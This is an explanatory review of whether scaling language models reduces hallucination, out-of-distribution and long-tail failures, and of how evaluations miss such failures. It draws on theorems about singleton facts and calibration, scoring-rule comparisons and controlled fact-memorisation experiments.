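# Does scaling reduce the hallucination, out-of-distribution and long-tail failures that evaluation misses?

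## What scaling is, which failures are at issue, and how a test can miss them

Large language models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and closely related models work with images, sound or scientific data. Developers have improved all of these largely by scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more computing power. The models still state falsehoods with confidence, fail on inputs unlike their training data, and get rare cases wrong, and a good test score can hide these failures.

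Researchers disagree about whether further scaling will remove these failures, and they often conflate whether larger models fail less often with whether fewer of their failures go undetected. A model could fail less often than its predecessor and still have more undetected failures.

### How developers build a language model, and what they scale

A language model is a neural network, which consists of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable number, called a weight or parameter. Developers train the model in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

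In pretraining, the model works through an immense body of text and at each point predicts the next word, or strictly the next token, which may be only a fragment of a word. It assigns a probability to every candidate. The training algorithm then nudges the weights so that the word that really came next would have received a higher probability. Chained together, the predictions give a probability for any whole text:

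p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The model writes by picking a next word according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that no statement in pretraining is labelled true or false. The training data are only examples of fluent language, so a false sentence in a familiar form can easily get a high probability.

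Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" that can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one. Developers train the model further on selected examples, then have it generate answers and reward the better ones. The reward comes from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. This stage strongly affects whether a model ever answers "I don't know".

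Scaling means training with more parameters, data or computation, without a method aimed at a particular failure. Computation grows roughly with parameters times data, so doubling both about quadruples it. A targeted method addresses one kind of failure. Examples are retrieval (the model looks up documents before it answers), training a model to abstain, and collecting data on rare cases. The distinction is not always clear, since a bigger dataset usually includes some rare cases by chance.

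Reasoning time is a separate quantity. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before giving an answer, and a developer can increase the number of steps without changing the model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and this extra computation, rather than from model size alone. So if a 2026 model hallucinates less than a 2023 model, size may have had little to do with it. Even GPT-4.5, which OpenAI presented as an example of scaled-up pretraining, drew on innovations in architecture and optimisation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025).

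### Hallucinations, unfamiliar inputs and the long tail

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek gave a third expansion. All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know.

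Data are out-of-distribution when they come from a different source or process than the training data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives a small example in his interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*. In 1998 he trained simple neural networks to copy a number from input to output, using only even numbers in binary notation. The networks correctly copied some even numbers that were not in the training data, but failed systematically on odd ones. They failed because every even number ends in 0 in binary, so training never required them to output a 1 in the last place.

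The long tail consists of facts or situations that are each rare but together common. Birthdays are the standard example. Einstein's appears many times in the training data, while an ordinary person's may appear only once, in an obituary. Hardly anyone will ask about any one ordinary person, but there are so many of them that the questions add up.

These categories overlap but are not the same. If a model invents a date for the person in the obituary, the error is both a long-tail failure and a hallucination; if it had abstained, its response would have been unhelpful but not false. Marcus's odd numbers lay outside the training distribution, but they are not rare, since half of all whole numbers are odd. Some hallucinations concern ordinary things. Kalai and colleagues mention miscounted letters, which they attribute to models processing text as tokens rather than letters. A remedy for one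 kind of failure may therefore do nothing for another. For example, more text will supply more birthdays, but it doesn't change how a model represents letters.

### Four ways a test misses a failure

An undetected failure is one that the evaluation in use does not reveal. The simplest cause is that the test does not include the case. If Marcus had tested his networks only on even numbers, he would have seen no sign of the failure. Modern benchmarks have a subtler version of this problem, called contamination, where the test questions have leaked into the training data and the test no longer contains anything new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists contamination among the causes of an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real use.

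A test can also cover a kind of failure but include too few questions to catch it. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses will probably not appear in a test of 1,000 questions. Asking each question only once can also miss failures, because models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt correctly nine times and fail the tenth. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) criticises common benchmarks for favouring many different tasks over many repeats of the same prompt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that the reliability of AI agents, which includes consistency across repeated runs, has improved more slowly than their accuracy.

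A test can also miss a failure because the judge of the output mistakes it for a success. This judge, or detector, may be a person, another model or a trained classifier. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used a Google model to grade answers to the 6,000 factual questions in *AA-Omniscience* because it agreed with human graders more closely than the other models they tried. That is a sensible choice, but any mistake that the humans and the model share will remain. The risk is fairly low when answers are short and can be compared with a reference answer. A long report or a complicated program has no such reference, so a persuasive error is much more likely to go unnoticed.

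Lastly, the scoring rule can hide failures that the grader caught. Accuracy counts only correct answers, so it treats a wrong answer the same as a declined one. OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 75% of them incorrectly and gpt-5-thinking-mini only 26%, because the newer model declined to answer about half. Yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, with 24% to gpt-5-thinking-mini's 22%.

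### What the scores measure

An invented test of 100 questions illustrates how four commonly used scores differ. Model A answers almost every question, Model B often abstains, and Model C is a scaled-up version of A.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 45 | 70 |
| Wrong | 40 | 15 | 28 |
| Abstained | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| Accuracy (right ÷ all) | 50% | 45% | 70% |
| Overall error rate (wrong ÷ all) | 40% | 15% | 28% |
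| Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ not right) | 40/50 = 80% | 15/55 ≈ 27% | 28/30 ≈ 93% |
| Net score (% right − % wrong) | +10 | +30 | +42 |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Jackson and colleagues define it this way, but they also treat partly correct answers as a separate category. From A to C, the overall error rate falls from 40% to 28%, while the hallucination rate rises from 80% to 93%. The larger model answers more questions correctly, but when it lacks the answer, it more often gives a wrong one instead of abstaining. The same table can therefore be used to argue that scale helps or that it hurts.

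The net score combines both tendencies in one figure. Artificial Analysis, the company behind AA-Omniscience, now publishes it under that name. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess scores p − (1 − p) on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when p is above one half. A model that abstained from every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

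The names are used inconsistently, which causes confusion. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 announcement gives a SimpleQA "hallucination rate" of 37.1% and an accuracy of 62.5%. The two add up to 99.6%, so the 37.1% is evidently what the table calls the overall error rate. Under the other definition, the same results give a rate of 37.1/37.5, or about 99%.

### Failing less often and failing unnoticed

A simple formula keeps the two questions apart:

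undetected failures = failure rate × (1 − share detected)

Suppose a model fails on 20% of tasks and the checks catch 80% of those failures. Undetected failures then make up 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of tasks. If a larger model fails on 5% of tasks but the checks catch 40% of its failures, undetected failures make up 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%. Total failures fall by three quarters, but undetected failures fall by only one quarter. If the checks catch 10% of the larger model's failures, undetected failures rise to 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%, more than for the smaller model. The two models have the same rate of undetected failures when the checks catch 20% of the larger model's failures.

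The share of failures detected can fall that far without any error becoming more subtle. Of the original 20 failures per 100 tasks, the checks catch 16 and miss 4. If scaling removes 15 of the 16 they catch and none of the 4 they miss, 5 failures remain and the checks catch 1 of them. The share detected falls from 80% to 20%, but the number missed is still 4. A falling detection share alone therefore doesn't show that larger models make more deceptive mistakes, since scaling may only have removed the easily detected ones first.

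The share of failures detected is also the harder of the two quantities to measure. It depends on the detector and the task as much as on the model, and calculating it requires knowing about the failures the detector missed. In practice, that takes tasks with known answers or a second, better check.

### Three positions

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, holds that scale will largely suffice. In an early 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he stood by what he calls the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he wrote down in 2017. The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter little compared with computing power, the quantity and breadth of data, training time and an objective that keeps working at larger scale. His main example bears directly on unfamiliar inputs. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow range of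 literary text and did poorly on other kinds of writing; generalisation came with GPT-2, once the training data covered a broad range of internet text. Amodei was talking about capability in general, not hallucination. The nearest statement on hallucination is in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, which says that scaling up pretraining "decreases hallucination rates". This does not mean that scaling eliminates hallucination, and it leaves open how many of the remaining errors anyone would notice.

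Kalai and colleagues, most of whom were at OpenAI, think scaling reduces hallucination but leaves some errors that need other methods. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern reveals an obscure birthday, so a model that hasn't learned it can only guess or abstain. They don't regard hallucination as inevitable, because a model can always abstain, but they expect improvement to come from training and scoring that stop rewarding guesses. Size may not even help a model decide when to abstain. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to estimate how reliable its answer is. Results from *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), which tests models on programming requests that nobody could fulfil, are consistent with the view that scaling solves only part of the problem.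 From the smallest to the largest models, hallucination fell from 84% to 32% on theoretical impossibilities but only from 88% to 61% on plausible invented names. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, leans towards a similar view of AI as a whole. He told Big Technology that general AI probably needs one or two big innovations in addition to scaling.

Marcus believes that scaling does not fix the central failures. He told Hoffmann that even with more data, neural networks still break down on inputs far enough from their training set, as his did in 1998. He would combine them with older, rule-based AI. His claim that neural networks do not work for formal reasoning looks weaker since reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. But those models relied on long chains of thought and further training for reasoning, so their success is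 little evidence of what data and size achieve alone.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) makes the stronger claim that scale worsens some failures, based on long answers from model families of increasing size. In the Qwen3 family on one benchmark, the share of false claims at the start of an answer fell from 63% in the smallest model to 11% in the largest. But by the end of the answer, that share had risen by 14% in relative terms for the smallest model and 153% for the largest. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, which seems too strong. These figures imply about 72% false claims at the end of an answer for the smallest model and 28% for the largest, so the largest was still far more accurate there. The result on detection is harder to dismiss. Semantic entropy, a detector that samples several answers and measures how far they differ in meaning,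 gave scores about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in the run.

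## Theoretical reasons why some errors persist as models and data grow

Kalai and colleagues base their view that some errors persist despite scaling on theorems about pretraining. The theorems assume a finite amount of training text with no false statements. Real text contains errors that a model can copy, so a real pretrained model should, if anything, do worse than the theorems imply.

### Writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them

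The proof starts with judging whether a statement is valid, which is a simpler task than writing one. The plausible statements on a subject fall into two sets, V for the valid ones and E for the errors. For one person's birthday, V contains one date and E contains the other 364. Half the items in the test come from the training text, which is all valid, and half are picked at random from E.

Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to label it an error otherwise. Theorem 1 links the model's result on the test to its behaviour as a writer:

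generation error ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The generation error is the share of false statements among those the model writes.
- The misjudgement rate is the share of test items that the model labels wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays (1/364).
- δ measures miscalibration. Add up the probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold, add up how often the same statements occur in the training distribution, and δ is the gap between the two sums.

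The factor of 2 arises because the model writes a false statement above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/|E|, while that statement's weight in the test is only half of 1/|E|. True statements below the threshold cause errors less directly. They make up some share of the training text, and a well-calibrated model has to give about that much probability to below-threshold statements as a whole. Because few of those statements are true and each gets at most 1/|E|, nearly all of that probability goes to errors.

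Suppose a model has never encountered a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. This is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half the test, so the misjudgement rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives a generation error of at least 1 − 1/364, about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

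Pretraining should leave δ small. If a model gave its above-threshold statements too much or too little probability overall, multiplying those probabilities by a single corrective factor would improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the training loss with respect to that factor, and the slope is close to zero once training has settled. A model calibrated in this sense matches the frequencies of the text, but does not necessarily express uncertainty.

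Some errors covered by the theorem come from the model's design rather than missing data. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. Such a model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" in the same way as the version with "He", because it uses only the words "out of", so it gets at least half of these sentences wrong. More training text would not help, but a model that uses more of the preceding words can complete both correctly. Letter counting may be a modern equivalent. In ten trials reported by OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

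### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are hard for a different reason, which is that no pattern connects them. Theorem 3 covers such arbitrary facts. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and it accepts "I don't know" as valid. The key quantity is the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number N of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%:

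generation error ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If there are a billion examples about birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, the second term is about 0.55 percentage points and the third about 0.5, so a calibrated model errs at least 18.9% of the time. With only a million examples, the third term would be almost 12 points, making the bound much weaker. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient, calibrated learner whose error in the billion-example case would be at most about 20%. In this idealised setting, the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is therefore close to the singleton rate.

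The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. If 80 of 100 mentions concern Einstein and the other 20 each concern a different person, the rate is 20%, even though 20 of the 21 people appear only once.

The theorem's bound would hold even if a model perfectly recalled every singleton, meaning every fact that appears only once in its training data. Singletons matter because they indicate how much is missing from that data. Good–Turing estimation uses the same idea: if a naturalist's catch includes many species caught only once, many more species are probably still uncaught. *Forking* (2026), a paper on models that train repeatedly on the same data, gives the exact relation. A fact with probability p appears exactly once in n + 1 draws with probability (n + 1) × p(1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing by n + 1 leaves p(1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that the fact is absent from the first n draws and appears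 in the next one. Summed over all facts, this shows that the expected share of singletons in n + 1 draws equals the expected share of probability that belongs to facts still unseen after n draws.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. The first experiments trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before, on 10,000 statements about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. This slope of one half is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose. Four small transformer models fine-tuned on invented biographies also hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower.

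They then raised δ on purpose by repeating some of the biographies. Repeating 5% of them ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40% in the smallest model, T5-Small, although the singleton rate had not changed. The model had become overconfident about the repeated biographies and less often generated facts it had barely learned. In the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition cut it by only 8–10%. These experiments support the direction of the effect that the theory predicts, but its size depends on the model.

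A low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy either. Books and articles usually appear in many places, yet invented references have been a notorious kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be worse than databases at storing references.

### Why a model that abstains escapes the bound

Suppose the model answers "I don't know" to the birthday question, while the training text always gives the date. The model never states a falsehood, but it puts all its probability on a response that never occurs in the text, so δ is 1 and the lower bound drops below zero. When the facts are unlearnable, an error-free model must be miscalibrated in this sense, which post-training can cause. OpenAI reprints charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. The company concludes that hallucinations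 are inevitable only for base models.

Adding more "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact. People write "I don't know" when they lack a fact themselves, but the model may have read that fact elsewhere, or may lack facts that people write about confidently. Pretraining teaches the model to abstain about as often as the writers do, so it has to learn separately to abstain based on its own knowledge.

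Miscalibration alone is not enough to prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. When the training text is all true, a false statement must be a new one, so hallucination requires innovation. They prove that a model that innovates will also, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination as long as the model innovates. An earlier bound, by Kalai and Vempala, weakened as the dataset grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Both results assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption is reasonable for birthdays but much less so for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce a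 correct sum that nobody has written down.

### How much more data helps

If a calibrated model errs at about the rate of the unseen share, the benefit of more data depends on how fast that share shrinks. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked this out for a learner that memorises every example and fails on anything new. Rank the facts from most to least common, and suppose that the frequency of fact number i is proportional to i^(−a), which is a power law. The result follows in four steps:

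1. After n examples, the learner has probably met the facts with a frequency well above 1/n and missed those well below it.
2. The frequency falls to 1/n at a rank of roughly n^(1/a).
3. The facts beyond any rank r have a combined frequency proportional to r^(−(a − 1)).
4. The unseen share is therefore proportional to n^(−(a − 1)/a).

With a = 1.24, the last exponent is −0.24/1.24, or about −0.19, so ten times the data cuts the unseen share by 36%. A share that starts at 20% falls to 12.8% with ten times the data, 8.2% with a hundred times and about 5.3% with a thousand times. Halving the share takes about 36 times the data, and cutting it by 90% takes nearly 150,000 times. Researchers independently derived the same formula for human skill in debugging, assembly and repair work, according to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026).

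The value 1.24 comes from Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They looked at how often 65,026 concepts occur in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, and obtained 1.23 by one method (with a 95% interval of 1.18 to 1.30) and 1.24 by another. These are frequencies of academic concepts, not individual facts, and the exponent ranged from about 1.0 in broad fields to 3–4 in niche topics. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) also arrived at 1.24, by grouping the pieces of knowledge and skill that a language model had apparently learned. Smith and colleagues find the agreement striking, but the second estimate has an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and the same study expected 1.08 from the way performance improved with model size. Small differences in the exponent matter a great deal:

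| Exponent a | Cut in the unseen share from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the unseen share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 16% | about 11,600 times |
| 1.18 | 30% | 94 times |
| 1.24 | 36% | 36 times |
| 1.30 | 41% | 20 times |
| 2.00 | 68% | 4 times |
| 3.00 | 78% | 2.8 times |

So the theory supports "slow, and slower for some subjects than others" much better than it supports any particular number.

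The calculation also assumes that each example is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, but websites copy each other. If someone duplicated an entire training set, there would be no singletons left, and Good–Turing estimation would wrongly put the unseen share at zero, though the model would have learned no new facts. In Miao and Kearns's bigram experiment, repeating every example returned hallucination to its original level. New facts also keep appearing. Smith and colleagues assume in their model that further papers on a topic mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones. If so, the number of facts to learn grows with the dataset.

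Inference can reduce these errors. Hutter's learner can't combine the facts it has memorised, but a language model that has read someone's dates of birth and death may work out their age at death without having seen it. The share of unseen facts therefore overstates the error rate wherever some facts follow from others.

Curating data can fill a known gap that would otherwise take an impractical amount of extra data to fill. Progress is slow under a power law because most new examples repeat facts that are already common. If K facts are all equally likely to turn up, the unseen share after n examples falls as e^(−n/K), which is 37% when n equals K and 0.7% when n is five times K. If a developer adds a complete register of birthdays, the training data then includes everyone in it.

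The arguments so far assume that a model retains what it reads. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, compare a model to a Bloom filter, a compact program that checks whether an item is on a list and saves space by occasionally accepting one that is not. They prove that a model storing facts that follow no pattern under a memory limit faces a similar trade-off. Even with perfect data and training, its most efficient strategy is to give high confidence to some false claims rather than to abstain or forget. More parameters should reduce this kind of error, though only experiments can show how many facts a model of a given size holds. Even a low error rate could produce many errors because false claims can far outnumber true ones. If a model accepted just 1% of false birthdays, it would accept three or four wrong dates for every right one.

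### Is hallucination inevitable for every model?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim more generally in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no computable model can avoid hallucination, whatever its size, design or training. They imagine a world in which a function f gives the only correct output for each input, and they define a model as hallucinating if its output differs from f's on even one input.

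The proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. It lists every model in every state of training, and every possible input. It then defines a function f, which gives the correct answers, so that the correct answer to the first input differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one answer wrong. If the correct answer to each input must instead differ from the answers of all models up to that point in the list, each model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. Adding parameters or data doesn't prevent these errors, because the resulting model is already on the list.

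Computing time imposes a more practical limit. Listing all strings of n characters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2ⁿ steps, which is more than a quadrillion for n = 50. The time available to current models grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ, even with more layers.

"Inevitable" here means only that, for any model, there is some conceivable set of correct answers that the model fails to reproduce. The theorem doesn't show that the model errs on questions people actually ask, or how often. Xu and colleagues apply the result to real chatbots on the grounds that their formal world is part of the real one. That is the least convincing step in the paper, because nobody needs a chatbot to reproduce a function constructed only to differ from the chatbot's answers.

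The definition is also unusually strict. Taken literally, it counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, because f(s) is the only correct output for input s. Xu and colleagues accept in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their general theorem does not apply to a model with access to external knowledge. OpenAI's counterexample relies on both exceptions. A very limited assistant with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would not hallucinate if it answered only a fixed set of questions and well-formed sums, and said "I don't know" to everything else.

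Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its importance, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. For example, if a user picks the number i with probability (1/2)^(i+1), for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the chance of getting 20 or more is less than one in a million, although there are infinitely many such numbers. They prove that with enough correct training data the probability of hallucination can get as close to zero as one likes, even for the worst possible f. The learner in their proof is a lookup table that memorises the answers to all sufficiently short inputs. With 27 characters there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible inputs of length 20, so nobody could build such a table. They also show that, without further assumptions about language, no method can manage with much less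 data. The diagonal argument therefore doesn't explain real hallucinations, but their result gives little reason to hope that data alone will solve the problem.

Computability theory can also describe what a system loses by abstaining. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, notes that a system can trivially avoid false answers by never answering, and asks how many questions it could answer with guaranteed correctness. For some families of yes-or-no questions, no program can answer all of them correctly, even if it may abstain on everything outside the family. According to a related theorem by Bastounis and colleagues, summarised in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), systems that reason consistently and always answer must hallucinate on some classes of problem, including some in basic arithmetic. The remedy is again a function that detects when to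 abstain.

A language model can abstain by producing the tokens for "I don't know", and models such as gpt-5-thinking-mini do. This counts against the argument in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) that the transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot abstain because it must always produce another token.

### Questions that no model can answer

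Models of any scale will fail to answer some questions because the answer is not available. A medieval farmer's birthday, for example, may never have been recorded. A question can also rest on a false assumption, or leave out the context needed to choose between several meanings of an abbreviation. Other answers exist but are too hard to compute. OpenAI's example is a request to decrypt a message without the key, which no model can do as long as the cipher is secure.

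Unanswerable questions put a ceiling on accuracy and distort the comparison between models near that ceiling. Suppose 5% of the questions in a test are unanswerable and a very large model gets all the others right. If it guesses on the remaining 5%, its overall error rate is 5% and its hallucination rate is 100%. If it abstains, both are zero. Its accuracy is 95% either way, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the model that abstains. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself, so that a model can decide when a guess is worthwhile.

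### What the theorems leave open

The theorems address how often a model errs but not whether anyone notices. They suggest that, as data grow, errors about arbitrary facts should become concentrated in the rarest facts, which a test is less likely to include and a grader will find harder to check. But guesses about such facts tend to vary from one attempt to the next, so asking the same question more than once can expose them. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if the model knew, and got three different wrong dates.

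The theorems also do not establish how large any of these effects is in a current chatbot. The 20% singleton rate for birthdays is hypothetical, and Kalai and colleagues do not measure the rate in a real pretraining corpus. They assume that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training data, which they call unrealistic. Most importantly, post-training can improve δ by teaching the model to abstain or worsen it by teaching the model to bluff. The two OpenAI models compared on SimpleQA had almost the same accuracy, but one gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other. A difference that large is very unlikely to come from the number of facts missing from their training data.

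## Experiments that train models on a known set of facts

If a released chatbot gets a person's birthday wrong, its training data may have lacked the date or contained a false one, or the model may have been trained on the correct date without retaining it. Outsiders usually can't tell which, because few developers publish their data. They also can't isolate the effect of size, because two released models usually differ in data and post-training too. Some researchers therefore train models from scratch on facts they choose, so that they can vary the number of parameters, facts or repetitions and keep everything else the same.

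### Training on a knowledge graph

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, took their facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, which stores them as triplets of subject, predicate and object, such as a person, "date of birth" and the date. They turned each triplet into a short string and trained models of five sizes, from 3.15 million to 1.61 billion parameters, only on these strings. The smallest dataset was 1% of the graph, about 6.5 million triplets, and models made between 1 and 200 passes over it. The maximum was 20 passes on the 10% dataset and 2 on the full graph, which had over 550 million triplets.

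Each test gave the model a subject and a predicate, and the model completed the object. A completion counted as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects listed for that pair in the data. The models could not abstain, so this hallucination rate equals the overall error rate. Every training triplet appeared word for word in the data, with no false versions, so a hallucination about one of them means that the model failed to retain or recall a fact it was trained on.

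On a fixed dataset, larger models and longer-trained models hallucinated less, but the larger models' remaining hallucinations were harder to detect. A model of a given size needed at least 20 passes over the data to get close to its lowest hallucination rate, whereas developers usually make only one or a few passes over their text. The largest and longest-trained model still got about 5% of its training facts wrong on the 1% dataset. The best models were also about ten times the size usually considered optimal for the amount of training text, a standard from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of how best to divide a computing budget between parameters and data.

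With the same model size and number of passes over the data, models trained on the 10% dataset hallucinated more about their training facts than models trained on the 1% dataset. More data usually improves a model's predictions on ordinary text, but here each new triplet was one more fact to memorise and helped little with learning the others.

On facts absent from training, every model hallucinated at least half the time. Many of these facts were arbitrary, such as the names of tracks on an album. Long training eventually raised the hallucination rate on unseen facts, so the models with the best recall were not the best at generalising.

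The 5% figure also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Hron and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which follows the model's own probabilities. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token, and the rate fell to about 1.5%. But some questions, such as who co-wrote a paper, have several right answers. At a temperature of 0, a model gives the same one every time, so it makes fewer errors partly by leaving out true answers.

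In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on biographies of invented people and tested them on wordings that the models had not encountered for those people. Early in training, as soon as a model began to learn facts about individuals, it also became overconfident about people who were not in its data, instead of spreading its probability over many answers. Such a model can still be calibrated in the theorems' sense, since its training text never mentioned these people.

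### How many facts fit into a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage in bits. A fact with n equally likely values takes log₂ n bits, so a coin toss takes one bit. They also used invented people, and drew each person's attributes at random:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
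| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Subject of degree | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, this fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

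At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, enough for the attributes of about 294 million people, not counting their names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is also more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, although nobody has a precise way to count the bits of knowledge in a textbook. Storing the birth dates of all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, again without names, would take about 64 billion parameters, and many current models are larger than that. So a large model has room for obscure birthdays, but it would have to be trained on each one about 1,000 times.

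The same arithmetic helps interpret the 5% that remained in the knowledge-graph experiment. Even at 1 bit per parameter, the largest model had room for about 250 bits per triplet in the 1% dataset, which is probably more than a short triplet needs. The remaining errors therefore seem to come from training and sampling rather than a lack of space. In the 10% dataset, the same model had only about 25 bits per triplet, which may well be too few.

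Later work supports the finding that storage grows in proportion to model size more than it supports the figure of 2 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and obtained about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed their method with a different set-up and reports about 0.8. In both cases storage grew roughly linearly with the number of parameters. Storage also depends on the precision of the parameters. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded theirs from 16 bits to 8 after training, storage barely fell, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

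### Repetition and forgetting

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real facts from a table of 10 million companies. They defined a model's capacity C as the largest number of facts of which it could still recall 95%. Capacity grew linearly with model size, up to their largest model of 0.5 billion parameters. It grew with the number of passes E according to

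C = C\* − α × e^(−βE)

where C\* is the model's limit and α and β are constants. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models memorised almost nothing accurately, and the gains levelled off at around 1,000 passes. When Lu and colleagues gave a model 10% more facts than its estimated limit, it failed to learn them all even in 3,000 passes.

Lu and colleagues extrapolated in 2024 that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data to memorise the roughly 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database related to Wikipedia. This is compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks, though it sounds much more pessimistic. Lu and colleagues' estimate works out at 67 parameters per fact, or 67 bits at the rate Allen-Zhu and Li found for facts that appear 100 times, which is plausible for a name or a registration number. The exact figure is unreliable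 because the extrapolation covers a factor of more than 3,000 in model size. Lu and colleagues considered such training almost implausible. Models of that size now exist, but developers still don't make 100 passes over every rare fact.

The models also stored related facts inefficiently. Learning both who runs a company and which company that person runs took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. The same was true of two companies' longitudes and the difference between them, even though the difference can be found by subtraction. An exception was a pair of closely correlated attributes of the same company, such as its type and its type code, where learning one made the other easier to memorise. The result suggests that training alone doesn't compress facts just because they are logically connected. But these were very small models with no chain of thought, so it is weak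 evidence on whether a modern reasoning model can derive one fact from another.

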